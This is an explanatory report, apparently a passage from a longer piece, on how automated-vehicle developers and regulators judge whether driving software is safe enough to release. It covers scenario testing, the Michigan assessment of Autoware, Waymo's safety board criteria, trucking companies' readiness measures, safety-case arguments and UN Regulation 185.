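If everyone else on the road behaves reasonably, the system must not collide with anyone or break a traffic rule. One violation in any scenario fails the system and ends the evaluation, because it points to a design flaw. But if another driver does something unreasonable, a good system may still crash or have to cross a solid line to avoid crashing. The evaluation software then assigns a severity level to the outcome. It also assigns severity levels to thin safety margins and inconsiderate driving, such as braking in a way that confuses others.

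These severity levels feed an estimate of risk for each type of scenario. The regulator sets λ, the highest acceptable rate of outcomes at or above a given severity, per hour of driving. Traffic data supply e, the number of times per hour that a vehicle meets this type of scenario. The acceptable share of test runs with such an outcome is then

acceptable share = λ / e

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If vehicles meet a type of cut-in once an hour, at most one run in 10 million may end in that outcome. If they meet it once in 100 hours, the limit is one in 100,000. Under the Poisson rule for distance tests, a developer that wants 95% confidence needs about 30 million runs without that outcome in the first case and 300,000 in the second. Rare scenarios therefore need fewer test runs, provided that the runs represent how such scenarios vary in real traffic.

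Common scenarios remain a problem. Myers and Saigol consider 10 million runs where the acceptable share of severe outcomes is one in 10 million. As with ISO's 1/R distance, a result with no severe outcomes gives only 63% confidence, which is too low to show that the system is safe. Two severe outcomes would not show that it is unsafe either, because a system exactly at the acceptable rate has a 26% chance of producing two or more. The paper gives 18%, which is the chance of exactly two. Even three would not show that the system is unsafe at the usual 5% level. Where severe outcomes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting milder ones, such as eroded safety margins, on the principle that minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together.

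Another gap in the scheme is that the limit λ applies to each type of scenario separately, so the total risk it allows depends on how finely the regulator divides the catalogue. If the regulator splits one type of cut-in into ten and keeps λ the same, the scheme allows up to ten times as many severe outcomes from those cut-ins.

### The Michigan assessment

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan describe a test they built that an outsider could run without access to the developer's software. It begins with something like a driving test and continues with long runs in simulated traffic.

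The first stage, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or a pedestrian. The team uses human driving data to rate the difficulty of each test case. For cut-ins, it extracted 11,701 examples from a public dataset and calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision in each test case. It classed a case as high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers had braked that hard, and as infeasible if none had. The team excludes trivial and infeasible cases and samples the difficult ones most densely. The car attempts each case three times, and a collision in any run means it lacks the skill.

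The same group published the results in October 2026 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers, on simulated city streets in daylight and good weather. The system passed 6 of the 14 skills. A selection of the results shows how different the failures were:

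| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

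A system that crashes in 3% of left turns gets the same verdict as one that hits most pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so a decision-maker needs the percentages too. A system can also pass and still have a problem. Autoware passed the cut-in test but overreacted in 81% of runs, and Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end collisions.

In the second stage, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic instead of fixed scenarios. The other drivers make human mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle. The team tuned the frequency of these mistakes to real crash statistics. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it would be without the tuning.

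Most simulated driving is uneventful, so the software makes dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles more likely and then corrects for this when counting crashes. If a driver would naturally run a red light once in 10,000 opportunities and the software raises this to once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate as long as the natural frequencies are right.

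After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for average human drivers. At that rate, it would crash about every 330 miles even in ordinary simulated traffic, so the result does not show how well the method works for a system with a crash rate close to that of human drivers, where a release decision would be harder.

The laps also revealed unexpected defects. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an encroaching vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. The fault also casts doubt on the team's claim of 95% confidence in the first stage, which assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones.

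Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so their test could not have revealed perception errors such as mistaking a road sign for a vehicle. They also took a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software to a test track, where it passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a dummy child. They present this as a demonstration that outsiders can run the test on a commercial vehicle, since ten cases are far too few to assess one.

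### Choosing and weighting the scenarios

The main weakness of this approach is that a candidate only has to match the good driver in situations included in the test. To check how complete its own scenario library was, Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator had predicted after test drivers took over on the road, all in conflicts that someone else had started. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them, a quarter of the total. Vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways accounted for 46 of these. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but it had more than ten years of road testing, and a newer developer would probably have missed more.

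The number of scenarios of each kind matters too. Waymo does not weight them by how often they occur in traffic, so within a group, the result depends partly on how many variants its engineers wrote. Suppose that a group of 100 left-turn conflicts contains 90 slow turns and 10 fast ones:

| | Scenarios | Candidate's collisions | Reference driver's collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow turns | 90 | 5 | 15 |
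| Fast turns | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 17 |

The candidate passes easily. But if half of such conflicts on real streets involve fast turns, the candidate would have about 33 collisions per 100 conflicts, compared with about 18 for the reference driver.

Kusano and colleagues reply that the test is meant to show that the system can handle each kind of conflict, not to estimate a crash rate. Waymo uses other methods to assess overall risk. That is a fair defence of the test as one requirement among several, but it also means that passing the test is not enough to justify release.

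Waymo also avoids filling the library with scenarios that NIEON handles easily, reasoning that both drivers would get the same result and the comparison would not change. That is true only if the automated system also handles them easily. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The car that brakes for a road sign is an example of a failure in an easy scenario. An attentive human would drive on, and a reference driver would have no conflict to respond to. Waymo covers such failures with its other methods, which include hazard analysis and simulated drives based on recorded trips.

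Weighting scenarios by how often they occur in real traffic, as Myers and Saigol and the Michigan team do in different ways, corrects the balance between common and rare situations. But those frequencies have to be known, and any error in them carries over into the result. The weighting also again requires the large number of runs that scenario testing was supposed to avoid.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed for the UN guidance that manufacturers judge their test coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and rules of the road together. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a footnote in the proposal acknowledges that none of the four is enough alone.

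Supporters of scenario testing can also answer that the list of scenarios need not be fixed. Road testing adds cases, and simulated traffic like Michigan's produces situations that nobody wrote down. A developer would also find it harder to tune the system to the test, because that traffic varies from lap to lap. A fixed library is still useful because the developer can run the same scenarios on every release and see whether anything has got worse.

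## Several criteria weighed together by a company's safety board

Waymo applies twelve criteria before a release, one of which compares its system with NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver. The other eleven cover matters that this comparison leaves out, such as how easily an attacker could break into the system and how often cars get stuck in traffic. Supporters of this approach doubt that any single measure can capture all the risk, so they set targets for each criterion and have senior managers weigh the results together.

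Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, give the fullest public account of how a company's safety board weighs several criteria together. They work for Waymo but worded the criteria so that other developers could use them. They argue that a developer needs evidence about both average crash rates and behaviour in individual situations, though the debate has often treated these as alternatives.

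The criteria cover three layers of the service: the vehicle with its sensors and computers, the way it drives, and the operations around it, such as remote assistance and maintenance. An earlier Waymo paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), set out a framework for the driving layer that sorts hazards by factors such as how severe the harm could be and what part the car plays in the conflict. Reviewers can map each criterion onto such a framework to see where evidence is thin.

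### Checks on the engineering process

The system safety criterion concerns hazard analysis. Engineers look for causes of harm in malfunctions, specification gaps, design limits and foreseeable misuse. For each cause, they estimate the risk before any countermeasure, using its probability and the worst plausible injury. Causes whose risk exceeds a set target need mitigation. Reviewers check what share of the planned analyses is complete and whether engineers have implemented and verified the resulting safety requirements.

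For cybersecurity, analysts rate each known vulnerability by how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do. They also consider how likely an attempt is when they have the information. Serious vulnerabilities get detailed analysis and mitigation or go to other teams. A target for test distance would help little here, because attackers choose when to act, and miles driven without an attack can't be used to predict the next attempt.

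Verification and validation, the third of these criteria, starts from written requirements for the car and the service. Experts attach measurable tests to each requirement, and the work is complete when the tests pass. A requirement that has not passed its tests does not automatically stop the release. Analysts assess the remaining risk and refer anything above "very low" to the company's risk management process.

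Favarò and colleagues distinguish criteria like these, which mostly measure whether the company has done its work thoroughly, from criteria for the car's performance. Either kind can be numerical. A developer could finish every analysis on its list and still miss a road sign that its software mistakes for a vehicle, so a high completion rate alone is weak evidence that the car is safe.

### Predictions of how the system will drive

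One of the two collision criteria is collision avoidance testing, which compares the automated driving system with a reference driver such as NIEON. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum passing score.

The other, predicted collision risk, is closer to a tolerable rate of harm. Analysts estimate the candidate's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare this with a human rate adjusted to make the comparison fair. They combine collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with simulations of how events might otherwise have turned out. Reviewers then ask how confident they can be in the difference from the human rate, whether the candidate does worse than earlier releases, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

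A car can also endanger or obstruct people by stopping or slowing down. Waymo measures improper stops, slowdowns and strandings (stops that end with staff retrieving the vehicle) under "impeded progress". It sets target rates for such events near high-speed roads, for delays to other vehicles, for trips that the car cannot complete, and for collisions that blockages may cause. These targets depend on fleet size. For example, if cars each drove 200 miles a day and had a hypothetical one stranding per 10,000 miles, a fleet of 50 would have one stranding a day and a fleet of 5,000 would have 100.

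To assess compliance with road rules, the developer must first translate the law into requirements that engineers can test. The candidate must reach minimum scores in set groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, analysts also compare the predicted number of violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target. They also review a sample of individual events, because a harmless violation and a frightening one add equally to the count.

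Another criterion covers the car's behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people on scooters. Analysts collect notable events from all the other evaluations, add their own studies, and judge whether the behaviour meets targets that vary with the context. The judgement is qualitative, though some of the evidence, such as collision rates, is numerical.

The high-severity assessment focuses on situations that could seriously injure someone. Engineers list the ones they can reasonably foresee and check how well their tests cover them. They also track how quickly new ones appear, because a list that keeps growing is probably far from complete. The assessment covers how the candidate performs both when it causes the conflict and when it responds to someone else's mistake.

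### Managing known problems and watching the fleet

Three criteria deal with defects and risks found during testing or service. Under "conservative severity estimates", engineers rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, regardless of what happened. If a test car brakes for a road sign on an empty motorway, nobody is hurt, but the rating should reflect the harm that could have occurred if a lorry had been close behind. The work is complete when the company has decided what to do about every bug within the scope of the release.

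Risk management covers gaps between what the car should do and what engineers expect it to do. Engineers place each risk in a matrix of likelihood and severity, whose levels they calibrate against collision rates. A risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue", which someone has to review and approve within a time limit.

Field safety covers cars already in service. Staff watch for new sources of risk and can suspend all or part of the service. A company that can spot and stop problems quickly takes less risk with each new release, so reviewers also assess the monitoring programme.

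Overlapping methods give the company several chances to catch a mistake like that of the car that brakes for signs. Hazard analysis might predict the mistake, a simulation might show it causing a rear-end collision, the count of improper stops might rise, and a test driver might report a bug. But several of these methods draw on the same road data and simulations. If the simulator assumes that following drivers brake sooner than they really do, more than one result could look too good. Twelve good results are therefore less reassuring than they would be if they were independent.

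### From targets to a decision

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. Each method has a specialist owner who runs it and proposes the targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the proposals, and the Safety Board approves them, with or without changes.

Once a candidate is ready, each owner writes a report on how it performed and presents the findings. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Peña (2026) named the board's members as the Chief Safety Officer (Peña's own post), the Chief Product Officer and one of the two co-chief executives. According to Peña, Waymo doesn't issue a software update, increase its mileage or fleet, or change its service areas without this review.

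The reports combine tests of the candidate with data from earlier releases that behave similarly enough to be relevant. This makes better use of scarce road data than discarding it with each new version. However, someone has to judge how far an old result applies to new software. The same problem arises when a developer changes the system in the middle of a distance test.

The board also sees evidence outside the twelve criteria. New methods usually start as information only and may become formal criteria later, after what Favarò and colleagues call a graduation process. The board also sees measures of whether each software change made the intended improvement. Other reviews cover the company's readiness to run the service and handle incidents. A new vehicle model or set of sensors may prompt an extra review.

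Waymo's safety case documents the whole process and tests its reasoning. The team that writes it is independent of the people who developed or run the methods, and another internal reviewer checks the team's work for bias.

### Approval with limits

According to Favarò and colleagues, the board decides how a release goes into service as well as whether to approve it. It can exclude some driving conditions, cap the total mileage, shift miles between cities, or introduce the release gradually. Waymo announced a gradual start of this kind in July 2026, with driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa to be limited to employees at first.

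To illustrate these limits with invented figures, suppose a candidate meets eleven criteria but misses its target for predicted collisions, with 1.2 injury collisions per million miles against a target of 1.0. Engineers trace the excess to dense fog, which accounts for 5% of the planned miles. The predicted rate is 5 per million miles in fog and 1.0 elsewhere. The company had planned to drive 10 million miles with this release.

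| Decision | Miles driven | Injury collisions per million miles | Expected injury collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as planned | 10 million | 1.2 | 12 |
| Cap the mileage | 2 million | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Exclude dense fog | 9.5 million | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Drive only in a city with fog on 1% of miles | 10 million | 1.04 | 10.4 |

The cap prevents four fifths of the expected collisions, but it doesn't make the car safer. A passenger on a five-mile trip still has a 6 in a million chance of being in an injury collision, or 25 in a million if the trip is in fog. The risk to people crossing the street in front of the car is also unchanged. Excluding fog allows more collisions in total than the cap does, but it brings the rate down to the target and removes the most dangerous trips.

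A cap is more useful as protection against a wrong prediction. If the true rate were 3.6, three times the estimate, the capped fleet would have about 7 injury collisions where the full fleet would have 36. Seven or more would be a clear warning, since a fleet with a true rate of 1.2 would have that many only about 1% of the time. But the board could not tell from 2 million miles whether the rate was 1.2 or the target of 1.0, because the expected numbers of collisions, 2.4 and 2, are too close together.

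The benefit also depends on who drives the 8 million miles that the fleet does not. If human drivers cover them at a rate of 3 injury collisions per million miles, they will have about 24 collisions, compared with 9.6 for the fleet. The cap then reduces the harm involving Waymo's cars but increases the total on the road. And if the company releases five versions in a row with the same flaw and the same cap, it can expect the same 12 collisions that the cap was supposed to avoid.

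Favarò and colleagues argue that limiting mileage controls residual risk because it limits exposure. That is true of the fleet's total expected harm, but a developer whose acceptance criterion is a rate per mile, or the risk to an individual, can't meet it by driving less.

### What an outsider can check

Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo compares predicted collisions with human driving, but they publish no targets, such as how much better than a human the candidate has to be. They also give no formula for combining the twelve results, and call the combination a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk". Waymo had already said in 2020 that it used "careful safety and engineering judgment" to combine the outputs of its methods.

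No criterion has formal priority over the others, and according to the 2025 paper, a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. Two boards could therefore receive the same twelve reports and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. An outsider who suspects a decision was too lenient has no threshold to compare the results with and no calculation to repeat.

The board can be strict even without ranking the criteria. A single event can block a release or restrict a service already running, and Favarò and colleagues report that both have happened. But the board decides when an event is serious enough to justify either step.

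Setting targets in advance gives some protection against pressure to launch, but less than in a distance test, where a candidate that misses its target fails. The board can still approve a candidate that misses a target, perhaps with limits. The same three executives approve both the targets and the release, and one of them is responsible for the product. If they relaxed a target between cycles, people outside the company might not know.

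Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way. They also want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which metrics to use. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary for the public, adds that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Waymo has explained elsewhere how it sets targets for some methods, including the rule for comparing its system with NIEON.

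It seems possible to calculate part of the total. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes multiplying the probability of a crash in each scenario by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adding up the results across the whole ODD. This would give one figure for the risk from driving, if the developer knows the scenario frequencies. It would not cover a cyberattack or an unfinished hazard analysis, so Waymo has a good case that the twelve criteria do not reduce to a single number.

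That argument doesn't explain why the individual targets are secret. Waymo already compares its predicted collision rate with another number, and it could publish both without deciding how to weigh them against cybersecurity. Agreement on common benchmarks might come sooner if regulators could see what the largest operator requires of itself.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited how it manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and checked whether Waymo applied its policies consistently. They found that the programme followed guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, and met an ISO standard for safety cases. This is evidence that the process exists and that people follow it. However, an auditor can confirm this without judging whether the targets are strict enough, and the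 announcement gave no thresholds.

Waymo publishes its crash record, so outsiders can also look at results after release, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk.

Other developers should be careful about copying the list. Favarò and colleagues warn that the criteria alone are not sufficient, because each depends on tools, staff and procedures that Waymo has revised over several years. A newer company could produce twelve reports with the same headings without having comparable tools, staff or procedures to support them.

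### What other developers disclose

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, also leaves the decision to a board of senior leaders. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the decision as a "holistic assessment of safety", for which completing the safety case is a key threshold. Aurora has published the framework of claims behind that case. The report also mentions a performance bar that a release must meet, but gives no value for it in its account of release decisions.

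Aurora's staff have to close every claim in the safety case to complete it. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, a team first defines what evidence would satisfy the claim, other teams gather that evidence, and specialists called Safety Case Leads either accept it or ask for more. Deciding early what counts as sufficient serves the same purpose as setting a target before a test.

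Aurora can close its safety case even if the truck has failed some tests. When a requirement fails, the company can resolve the risk, mitigate it or have the board accept it. It also considers commercial performance and business and legal matters in the same release process. Like Waymo, Aurora limits exposure at the start. It planned to send out an empty truck first, then haul customers' freight with a single truck, and then add more trucks.

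Aurora tracks its progress with an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", which stood at 97% at the end of October 2024, about six months before the planned launch. Kodiak, another trucking company, uses the same name for its own measure, which it defines as the percentage of claims and supporting evidence in its safety case for long-haul driving that it considers materially complete. Kodiak's score rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

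A figure of 93% describes how much of a list the company judges it has finished, not how safe the truck is or how likely it is to be ready. The remaining items may be the hardest, and Kodiak reported that they were mainly final verification and validation, which could still reveal a serious problem. The figure also applies only to long-haul use. Kodiak already had 35 trucks running without anyone in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, while its long-haul case was incomplete.

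PlusAI, which supplies driving software to truck makers, has published three measures every six months since PlusAI (2025) introduced them. The latest figures come from PlusAI (2026):

| Period | Safety case readiness | Trips without remote assistance | Miles driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 69% | 97% |
| First half of 2025 | 86% | 76% | 98% |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 79% | 99.2% |
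| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 99.8% |

Safety case readiness covers the "completeness, maturity, and evidentiary support" of the case, according to PlusAI's *Our Commitment to Safety*. The company wants readiness to reach 100% and more than 90% of trips to run without remote assistance before a commercial launch planned for 2027. Readiness rose by 11 percentage points in one half-year, then by 4.1 and 3.3 in the next two. At the latest pace, the remaining 6.6 points would take another year, which fits the launch date but leaves little room for further slowing.

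The other two measures reflect efficiency more than safety. A truck that requests help when it is unsure may be safer than one that carries on, yet the request counts against it. A truck could also drive 99.8% of its miles autonomously and still be dangerous if human drivers had to take over in the remaining 0.2% to prevent crashes.

Gatik, which runs driverless delivery trucks between warehouses and shops, made the strongest promise of outside review. Gatik (2024) announced an assessment of more than 700 "safety portfolios", to be completed before it operated without drivers at scale. TÜV SÜD was to confirm that the safety case fully met UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) lists six areas for that assessment, including safe testing, safety culture and cybersecurity.

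In April 2025, Gatik (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had "independently validated" two phases of the work. The company then replaced the press release with a corrected version, which called the review a "preliminary assessment" of its approach and a "progress checkpoint" (Gatik, 2025). That is a much weaker result, because the review covered how Gatik was building its case and left open whether the finished case would be sound.

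Gatik began driverless operations later that year. In a 2026 announcement, it said that "key components" of its framework had been independently reviewed before the launch, but did not say that all 700 portfolios were complete. By August 2026 it had completed 85,000 driverless orders (Wasson, 2026, *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands*). Assessing risk would also require knowing how far the trucks drove and how often they crashed.

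## A safety case put before an approval authority

The boards at Waymo and Aurora judge their own companies' work. Some people would prefer an outside authority to do this. The developer would still choose its acceptance criteria and argue that the system meets them, but the authority would examine the argument and could refuse approval.

Supporters of leaving the criteria to the developer argue that a regulator writing its own tests would have to cover every kind of vehicle and every place it might drive, and that those tests would suit the designs that existed at the time. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering firm, proposed that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator instead of following a fixed method. The report would describe the vehicles and how they operate, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's safety management. It would also have to explain why the evidence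 as a whole is enough. Developers could then use different methods, and the regulator would still have a record to scrutinise.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car brakes without cause at most once in 10,000 km". Evidence includes test results, analyses and records. An argument is the reasoning for why evidence, or a group of narrower claims, is enough to establish a claim. The developer starts with a broad claim about safety and breaks it down into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

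MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) suggests a top-level claim about avoiding harm to people and presents two contexts for it. In one, the vehicle is part of a transport service, so the case has to cover everything that contributes to the service. The other follows the vehicle from development through maintenance to decommissioning. A developer that considers only one context could miss hazards that the other would reveal.

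Developers can also start from a template. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates for setting safety requirements, analysing hazards and using a safety monitor in a system that includes machine learning. In a method from the University of York, developers fill in a standard pattern for the argument about verification. Templates make it harder to forget a step, but a developer can fill one in without thinking about the particular vehicle.

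### One claim about braking, from top to bottom

Suppose the maker of the car that brakes at misread signs puts its earlier calculations into a safety case, with the same invented figures:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The car poses no unreasonable risk on the roads where it will operate | A claim like number 2 for every hazardous behaviour |
| 2. Unwarranted braking seriously injures someone at most once in 10 million km | Claims 3 and 4 combined |
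| 3. At most one unwarranted stop in 1,000 causes a serious injury | Data on gaps between vehicles, and simulations of following drivers |
| 4. The car brakes without cause at most once in 10,000 km | A 30,000 km drive without an unwarranted stop |

A reviewer can attack the case at any level. Specialists call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a "defeater".

Claim 4 rests on a test drive with no recorded unwarranted stops, so the reviewer might ask who checked the recordings. If the checkers notice only 80% of unwarranted stops, the drive supports a limit of one stop in about 8,000 km, which is not good enough. The reviewer might also ask which software version was used. If the developer changed the perception software after 20,000 km, the release candidate drove only 10,000 km, which supports a limit of one stop in about 3,300 km.

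The choice of roads could make the test result even more misleading. Suppose 10% of the test took place on motorways, but customers will do half their driving there. A car that brakes without cause once in 1,000 km on motorways, and never elsewhere, would have a 5% chance of completing the test without doing so. In service it would brake without cause once in 2,000 km, five times the rate that claim 4 allows.

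Claim 3 could be false even if the test drive was flawless. If real drivers fail to avoid a collision twice as often as the simulated ones, the car will injure twice as many people as the case predicts.

The reviewer might also notice that the argument for claim 2 covers only collisions from behind, not falls inside the car. The developer would need to add a branch to the argument for falls, or require passengers to sit and wear seat belts and provide evidence that they do.

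Finally, the reviewer can accept every number and still reject the conclusion. The reviewer may consider one serious injury in 10 million km too many for a single hazardous behaviour, or may object that most of the stops could happen at one sign, where the risk is far above average. The test drive is irrelevant to the first objection and provides little evidence on the second.

The developer can often fix a weakness in the safety case, for example by doing more test driving on motorways or by keeping the car off them. But reviewers find only the weaknesses they have the time and expertise to look for.

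### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted this approach in June 2026, when it voted for two instruments with a common technical basis. China, the European Union, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed one of them, the global technical regulation, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

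UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation binds the countries that apply it and that they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into domestic law. An approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while a country using the global version may designate another assessor.

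The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date the rules take effect. This date applies to Regulation 185, whose six-month objection period is still running. More than one-fifth of the 1958 agreement's members would have to object to block it, according to the United Nations notice. The global regulation has no such waiting period. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each country should then start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot adopt it has to explain why in writing.

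The United States will almost certainly not copy the draft into its own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### What the manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

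The safety management system is the company's set of processes for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS. It includes regular independent audits, internal and external. An audit of these processes supports the safety case but can't replace it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers, suppliers and technology companies, similarly commented on the January draft that rules about processes do not set a minimum level of safety. It also complained that the draft did not state how often audits should take place, what qualifications auditors need, or whether one country would accept another's audit.

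Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their test environments are credible. For the braking car, this would mean comparing the simulated following drivers with real ones, since claim 3 depends on the simulated drivers. The draft also called for records of the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that assessors should instead look at how reliable the results are.

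A country may also have its assessors run confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how to select scenarios for these tests, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). When selecting them, the assessor may consider the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. Tests selected this way are a good check on those claims, but are less likely to reveal a danger that the manufacturer overlooked unless the assessor also looks beyond the safety case.

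The safety case contains a description of the system, the safety concept, and the claims, arguments and evidence. It has to show that the manufacturer has identified and dealt with the hazards and left no unreasonable risk. It also needs an independent review, but the January draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the developers. If this were allowed, the authority might be the first outsider to examine the argument.

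Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report these events to the authority. The January draft used medical attention and towing as thresholds for reporting. The trade group warned that these thresholds would cover cases where someone picks up a bandage at a pharmacy or a broken sensor stops a car from driving. The vehicles must also store data about safety-relevant events. A May 2026 amendment proposal, also listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it.

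### What the rules require of acceptance criteria and coverage

The draft is less precise about risk than about recordings. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but companies may interpret this standard differently. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, so a manufacturer that uses a tolerable rate of harm, a confidence level or a test distance must set its own.

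The draft's driving requirements are qualitative but can be very strict. One is that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause" a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that no driving system can meet an absolute ban, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping, and recommended relying on the principle of no unreasonable risk. A reviewer who took the ban literally would have to reject the braking car's safety case, because claim 2 allows for some collisions, while a reviewer who applied the unreasonable-risk principle might accept it.

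Coverage also depends on judgement. The authority audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis, which has to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The trade group complained that the draft did not indicate how many scenarios are "sufficient", which would leave companies with an endless obligation to test.

Negotiators could have answered this complaint in the guidance document that accompanies the two regulations, but they moved toward less detail on at least two points. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers explain their choice and number of scenarios for testing how a system falls back to a safe state. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission's revised text removed references to statistical methods for determining sample size. A subgroup also proposed deleting the guidance on criticality (how dangerous a situation is) because no option won consensus. GlobalAutoRegs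 notes that the subgroup considered the 2024 UN guidelines sufficient.

The guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers the evidence manufacturers should provide, the structure of the safety case, test environments and monitoring. It is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The document adds no requirements of its own, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). By then, Regulation 185 should have been in force for more than a month, and authorities may already have received applications. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has separate guidance on safety targets and acceptance criteria for the EU's own rules.

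In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether they need to examine a particular item.

### Finding out that a claim no longer holds

Traffic, software and road signs change after an authority approves a safety case. UL 4600, the standard that Gatik planned to meet, deals with this through safety performance indicators. For each indicator, the developer attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

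For claim 4, the indicator could be the rate of unwarranted stops in service. Suppose the fleet drives a million kilometres a month. At the limit of one stop in 10,000 km, it would average 100 stops a month. If it has 130, chance is a poor explanation, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have 130 or more in only about 0.2% of months. With one serious injury per 1,000 stops, 130 stops would cause 0.13 injuries on average, so the developer would probably learn that the claim was false before anyone was seriously injured.

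Indicators can also test the assumptions behind a claim. The developer assumed that another vehicle is dangerously close behind in 10% of unwarranted stops. If fleet data show 25%, the car will injure two and a half times as many people as predicted, although the rate of stops has not changed. Someone tracking only crashes might need years to notice.

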